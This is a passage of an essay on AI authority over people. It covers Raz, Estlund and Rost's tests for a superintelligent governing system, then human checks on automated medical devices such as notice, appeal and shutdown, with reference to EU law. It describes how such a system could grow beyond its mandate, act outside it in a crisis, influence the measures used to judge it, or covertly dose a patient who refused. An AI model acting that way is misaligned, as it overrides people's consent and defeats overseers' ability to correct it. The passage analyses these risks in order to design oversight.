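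Raz also restricted his account to matters in which acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Insulin doses probably qualify, but choosing whom to marry does not, even if software could predict happy marriages more accurately than the couple could, because part of what people want from a marriage is to have chosen it. Many choices fall in between, such as whether to have a risky operation, and people will disagree about them. But a machine that managed every part of life would also control choices, such as marriage, that Raz's restriction excludes.

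The service conception also applies only to an authority whose directives people can follow. The humanoids prevent Underhill from driving instead of persuading him to stop, and the God Machine changes what a would-be murderer wants instead of ordering him to abandon the murder. Raz's account might support a machine that issued good instructions, but it doesn't support one that secretly altered the people it ruled.

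In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people does not make someone their boss. He calls the mistake of thinking otherwise the expert/boss fallacy. A dietician at a dinner party may know exactly what the other guests should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to take away their plates. Estlund's argument allows that experts exist, but he thinks that people can reasonably disagree about who they are, and that political power has to be acceptable to everyone with a reasonable point of view.

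Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sees the same distinction in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but only with written warnings about its limits. The software could inform a sentence but not determine it. Later research suggested that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers. Even a perfect prediction would not settle how long a defendant should spend in prison, because that also depends on what he deserves and how much risk the public should bear.

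Raz's account avoids part of Estlund's objection, because Raz does not infer authority from knowledge alone. The directives must actually help, and the matter must be one on which it is acceptable not to decide for oneself. But somebody has to judge whether these conditions hold. If the machine does, its authority again rests on its own claim to expertise, and Estlund's objection still applies.

### When the ruler far outthinks the ruled

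Rost argues that theories of government rest on an assumption nobody has needed to state, that rulers and ruled think in roughly the same way and at roughly the same level. He calls this cognitive comparability. To find out what happens when it is false, he imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. Existing governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the role and must renew it periodically, and the machine at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests, trying each first on an existing institution.

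| Test | Existing institution | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens assess its reasons? | Sentencing software in Wisconsin | Fails; needs new theory |
| Non-domination: can citizens contest its decisions? | European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | EU procedure for objections by national parliaments | Fails; better design might help |
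| Resilience: can society cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |
| Accountability: must it answer for what it does? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |

Rost's most useful finding is that the checks on a ruler could all fail together. Few people can follow everything a central bank does, but legislators can question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. If one check is weak, the others still work. But each relies on people who can judge the bank's performance. If nobody can judge a ruler's performance, questioning the ruler, measuring its results and voting to replace it all lose their value at once.

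The same problem affects Raz's account as Rost reads it, since people must be able to assess an authority's record before they can tell whether following it helps them. A superintelligence could change the world so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it. It could also influence the measures people use to judge it. The survey in Williamson's town, where the humanoids score 100 out of 100, would be an extreme example.

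Rost distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand a machine's reasoning. It may be opaque because we lack the tools to inspect it, or because a company keeps it secret, as with the sentencing software. Better tools or a court order could solve that. It may also be incomprehensible, meaning that people could not follow it even with full access. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because a machine that used only reasoning we could follow would lose the advantage that justified giving it the role.

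That last step is not justified, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Hardly anyone could find the two large prime numbers whose product is a given 200-digit number, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to check. Similarly, a machine might find a water treaty that no diplomat would have thought of, and diplomats could then check that it gives each country enough water. Citizens need to understand the justification for a decision, which may be far simpler than the search that led to it. Rost's argument is much stronger for decisions whose effects nobody can check for decades, such as how to redesign an economy.

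Pettit suggests a test for human governments that shows what citizens would lose in those cases. If a government decides to build a prison near a woman's home, the system should give her good reason to think that this was just tough luck and could have happened without any hostility from officials. She can read the report that compared the sites and go to court. If a superintelligence chose the site for reasons that no human could follow, she might be unable to tell bad luck from ill will, even if the choice was fair.

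Rost considers the objection that he has rigged the result by taking his tests from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on them, so the tests don't simply reject everything. This is a fair reply, but it does not answer someone who thinks only good outcomes matter. Rost calls the argument from outcomes the strongest case for government by AI, and answers that people would still need an independent way to find out whether the outcomes were good. He considers only a single machine, though he suggests that several superintelligences with different goals might check one another. That could help with breakdowns, but it would help less with domination if the machines could agree among themselves and the people could do nothing about it.

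The limits on the machine's role would be hard to keep even if nobody broke a rule. Rost describes three ways the role could grow. Legislators give the machine another job because it does the first one well. In a crisis it acts beyond its mandate, and they approve this afterwards because it worked. Problems also overlap, so a machine responsible for a pandemic treaty soon has reasons to get involved in farming, travel and schools. Rost's imagined case requires regular votes on whether to renew the arrangement, but this remedy might fail. After the machine has run the hospitals and the power grid for thirty years, hardly any humans may still know how to run them, and voters who wanted to end its rule might not dare to.

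## Notice, refusal, appeal and shutdown

Insulin pumps, news feeds and the dispenser are far simpler than a superintelligence, and people can still find out what they do and switch them off. Seven checks could make their operators answerable to the people they manage: notice, refusal without penalty, a human who can override the machine, explanations people can use, independent appeal, permission that expires, and shutdown.

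### Notice

An operator can notify a person before or after a machine acts. Notice beforehand meets the objection to version 2 of the dispenser, in which the woman never learned that there was a decision to make. Notice afterwards can't give her that decision back, but it lets her complain, ask a doctor about side effects and refuse the next dose. Without either, most of the other checks are useless to her, because she can't appeal against something she doesn't know about.

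Notices often fail because people don't read them, and sending one about every dose would make this worse. The woman is more likely to read a notice that arrives only when something unusual happens, such as a third night in a row at the maximum dose.

Some US states require health-care providers to tell patients when they use AI. In California, since January 2025, a message that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients since September 2025. A second Texas law, in effect since January 2026, requires providers who use AI in treatment to disclose it by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

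These laws give patients information but no right to insist on care without AI. A Texas hospital could comply by handing patients a form at reception on the morning of treatment, when few would leave. Illinois goes further for therapy, where a therapist needs the client's written consent to use AI to help record or transcribe a session.

Mittelstadt thinks that AI systems should identify themselves when they interact directly with patients, but is less sure whether clinicians should always disclose that they use AI. A hospital could fairly argue that it needn't disclose software that sharpens an X-ray image, since surgeons don't announce every instrument they use. That argument doesn't apply to the dispenser, because the dispenser makes decisions, unlike a surgical instrument.

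### Refusal without penalty

A right to refuse gives a person little protection if she loses her treatment by using it. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the World Health Organization says that nobody should lose essential services for withholding consent to machine learning. Protecting refusal in this way answers the objection to hard paternalism, because the person's informed choice prevails over the machine's.

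Refusing automated care can leave a patient worse off even when nobody means to punish refusal. Suppose a clinic's software renews a prescription today for $4, while an appointment with its doctor costs $100 and takes three weeks to get. The appointment costs more because the doctor's time is expensive. But if most patients choose the software, the clinic may employ fewer doctors, and the wait may grow to three months. The patients who accept the software would then have made it harder for everyone else to refuse. A health service could pay to keep some human appointments available, but it would have to defend the expense to patients who don't want them.

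Users of some machines, such as the iLet, can't refuse one part of what the machine does without losing the rest. A dispenser with a button for "less tonight" would let the woman do so. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that consent to data processing be as easy to withdraw as to give. A similar rule would be useful for devices. If the woman could turn on automatic dosing with one touch, the rule would let her turn it off with one touch.

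### A human who can override the machine

The Finnish care-home residents who feared a robot nurse wanted somebody they could question and persuade. A human supervisor can meet that objection and also catch cases the software doesn't fit, such as a former night worker who is up at 3 a.m. out of habit.

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, overseers must be able to monitor and stop the system, and to interpret, disregard or reverse its output. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

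But supervisors may defer too readily to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Article 14 requires only that supervisors be able "to remain aware" of this tendency, and awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors trained in using AI would catch errors in its advice. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training, and each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained no errors scored 85 percent, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73 percent. The trial was small, and deference to the AI doesn't explain the whole gap, because the second group also had no good advice in those three cases. But the trial does show that trained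 doctors missed many of the errors.

Experienced reviewers are better at catching automated errors, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced readers were right 82 percent of the time when that rating was correct, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Accuracy among the least experienced fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

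Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that users can't tell when to stop trusting AI systems, because the systems seldom show signs of failure and can be wrong while reporting high confidence. By contrast, a person can see that a shovel is broken, and a radiographer can see that a patient is breathing during an MRI scan and pause it. As a result, some users rely on AI systems too much, while others distrust them and lose the benefit of good advice.

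More accurate software can make human reviewers less likely to catch its errors. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who trust automation more are less likely to notice its failures. Suppose a nurse approves 30 dispenser doses a night. If the software gets one dose in 20 wrong, she sees one or two mistakes a night and stays alert. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, a mistake comes up about once a month, and she is less likely to catch it. The more accurate software still harms fewer people, but the nurse's approval protects patients less than it appears to.

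Supervisors can also lose the skill they need to disagree with an automated system. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. This was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients might explain part of the fall.

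An operator could ask the nurse to write down the dose she would choose for the patient before seeing the machine's recommendation. This takes time, but it gives her an independent judgment to check the recommendation against. A second nurse would help only if she did the same, since two people who both start from the machine's recommendation can make the same mistake.

The operator also needs to find out whether the nurse is paying attention. If she never changes a dose, the machine may be choosing doses well, or she may have stopped looking. Airport X-ray software sometimes adds images of weapons to scans of harmless bags to test whether screeners notice. A clinic could similarly show the nurse some wrong doses, prevent the dispenser from releasing them, and count how many she catches.

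### Reasons a person can use

A usable reason identifies something a person can dispute, correct or change. If a patient is told "Your dose went up because the mattress recorded you out of bed five times on Monday", she can answer that she had a stomach upset. A notice that says only "We personalise your dose with machine learning" gives her nothing to respond to. Giving a usable reason meets the objection to opaque machines and treats the patient as someone whose answer could matter.

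The European Commission's *Article 86* describes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The EU AI Act's recital on this right, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, so an operator could argue that a nurse, rather than the software, made the decision. Article 86 doesn't oblige anyone to change a decision after explaining it. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), asks for guidelines that would give people explanations they can act on and link those explanations to redress.

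Accurate reasons also help people evade a system. If the woman knows that movement raises her dose, she may lie awake without moving. In her case this does little damage, and a sensible operator would conclude that she doesn't want the drug. Evasion is a more serious problem for platforms that scan for suicide risk, whose users already disguise the words that trigger an alarm.

### Independent appeal

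An appeal should go to somebody who doesn't work for the operator, can see the machine's records and can change the decision. The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's renewals in Utah worked for the company, so their review could catch errors but was not an appeal in this sense. Appeal meets the objection about domination because it lets people effectively contest what the operator does to them, as Pettit requires.

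Appeals often come too late. A sedative works within an hour or so, while a tribunal may take weeks. A young woman in England who was secretly given hormones had already gone through puberty by the time a court ended the treatment.

If a change can wait, the operator should suspend it until the appeal is over. The woman would stay on half a milligram while a panel considered whether to raise the dose to one and a half. In an emergency, it is reasonable to act first and review the decision afterwards. An urgent and irreversible treatment needs a faster reviewer than a panel, such as an outside doctor on call at night.

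Article 26 will require organisations to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A patient who discovers a secret dose after a year might therefore find that the records are gone. A person who has dementia, or who doesn't know about the machine, is unlikely to appeal at all, so somebody should review her case even if she doesn't appeal.

The AI Act already lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, as Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* notes. The authority must take complaints into account when it monitors the market, but the Act doesn't entitle the person who complains to a new decision about her own dose.

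### Permission that expires

If permission expires on a fixed date, the operator has to ask again, whereas with open-ended permission the patient has to notice that something has changed. An expiry date therefore meets the objection that a person who consented once may not have consented to years of updates and rising doses.

The AI Act has a related safeguard for products. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This definition is a poor guide to when a patient should be asked again. If the manufacturer had always planned to recalibrate how the dispenser measures restlessness, the update might not count, even if it tripled the woman's usual dose.

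Renewal can become another box that people tick without reading. A useful renewal screen would show the woman her average dose over the past year, how many nights she received the maximum, and what the company has changed.

Expiry can also be dangerous. A person with type 1 diabetes could be in hospital within a day if her pump stopped because she had missed an email. The machine's permission to change doses should lapse, but treatment should continue at a dose she and her doctor have agreed on, and she should still be able to refuse it.

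### Shutdown

If people can reliably stop a machine, its operator's power lasts only as long as they allow it. Shutdown is therefore the most direct answer to the objection that a benevolent controller is still a master. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts a system "in a safe state". For a news feed, that can mean showing posts by date instead of ranking them. An insulin pump needs to fall back to a safe basic setting, because cutting off insulin altogether could kill the wearer.

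Article 14 gives the stop button to the overseers, who may work for the operator, but not to the patient. A patient with capacity should have one too, like the magnet that people can use to suspend their epilepsy implants. A regulator may also need to stop every device at once. If a fault affects 100 of 10,000 dispensers and nobody knows which, stopping them all will interrupt treatment for the 9,900 people whose machines work properly.

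A stop button doesn't help people who can no longer manage without the machine. Just as hospitals test their backup generators before the power fails, a care home could run one night a month without its dispensers, with nurses assessing residents and giving sedatives by hand. This would show whether the home could cope with a shutdown and help nurses keep the skills they need to override the machine.

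### What European law requires now

If the woman lives in Dublin, Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to her. As DPO Centre's *Article 22* sets out, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the exceptions are narrower, and the operator needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* mentions human intervention as one possible safeguard when an exception applies. The UK has replaced Article 22 with its own provisions, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

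An operator might try to avoid Article 22 by having a nurse approve each dose, but this may not work if she approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Even where Article 22 applies in full, a doctor can look at the same readings and prescribe the same dose, because the article gives the woman a claim to a human decision-maker but no right to be left alone.

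Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that the ban applies only when several conditions are all met, including that the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban on exploiting people's age or disability has the same harm condition. A meal app that secretly steers customers towards salad would almost certainly be legal under these bans. The operator in version 4 would argue that the woman sleeps better, and a regulator would have to show that significant harm was at least likely.

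Legislators can make a ban depend on consent. From 2 December 2026, Article 5 will also forbid AI systems from making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. An equally strict rule for all influence would be too broad, since it would probably outlaw much ordinary advertising. A rule limited to hidden influence on medical treatment would not have this problem.

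Most of the Act's other relevant duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent safety assessment, or because it helps keep such a product safe. The dispenser would probably belong to this second group.

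The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also says the changes preserve the level of protection. That may be true once the rules apply, but patients will go without them until then. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

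| Rule | Position in October 2026 | Would it help the woman? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (automated decisions) | Applies | Probably, if no human really reviews her doses and they affect her significantly |
| AI Act Article 5 (manipulation) | Applies | Only if significant harm is likely |
| AI Act Article 50 (telling people they are dealing with AI) | Applies since August 2026 | Only if the dispenser talks to her |
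| AI Act Article 14 (human oversight) | Starts in December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for products | Probably, from August 2028 |
| AI Act Article 26 (notice to people affected by decisions) | Starts in December 2027 | No, because this notice covers only Annex III |
| AI Act Article 86 (explanation) | Formally applies, but depends on high-risk rules that start in December 2027 | No, because it covers only Annex III |

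None of these rules gives people a general right to refuse automated management. The woman's right to refuse a sedative comes from the ordinary law of medical consent, which applies whether a nurse or a machine chooses the dose. People have less protection against software that only steers their behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't use profiling, but a user who chooses it still sees posts in an order the company picked.

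### The checks applied to the four dispensers

| Version | What the checks can repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She agreed to a range of doses | Expiry keeps her consent up to date, and her own off switch lets her withdraw it | The ordinary risks of a treatment she chose |
| 2. Nobody told her that doses change | Notice and a free choice can turn later doses into version 1 | She never consented to the earlier doses |
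| 3. She lacks capacity | Human override, automatic review and expiry make wrong or outdated doses less likely, and a relative can use the reasons and appeal for her | She still doesn't consent, so the justification has to come from capacity law |
| 4. She has refused, and the dispenser drugs her secretly | Notice ends the secrecy, and refusal, appeal or shutdown can end the dosing | Every dose she receives overrides her informed refusal |

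In version 4, the operator can't add all seven checks and continue. If it respects her refusal, it has to stop. If it only tells her what is in the cup, she can choose not to drink it, and the operator then has to give up or use force.

Suppose the operator keeps the secret from the woman but adopts every check that doesn't depend on her knowing. A nurse reviews each dose, an outside panel examines the case every month, permission expires after each review, and a regulator can shut the system down. She is much safer, because other people would probably notice an excessive dose, but she still swallows a drug she has refused. Similarly, the man whose robot mower cuts his neighbour's lawn against her wishes would still be trespassing if he hired an inspector to check the blades.

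The woman's treatment differs from a seat-belt law, which is public and doesn't put a drug into anyone's body. This weakens the operator's possible reply that democratic laws also bind people who object to them, as long as they can campaign for change. Being able to contest a decision reduces the operator's power over the woman, which answers the objection about domination, but it doesn't transfer her right to refuse treatment to whoever hears the appeal. A panel could properly ask whether she has capacity and understood what she was refusing. If the answer to both is yes, the only remaining decision is how to stop the drug safely.
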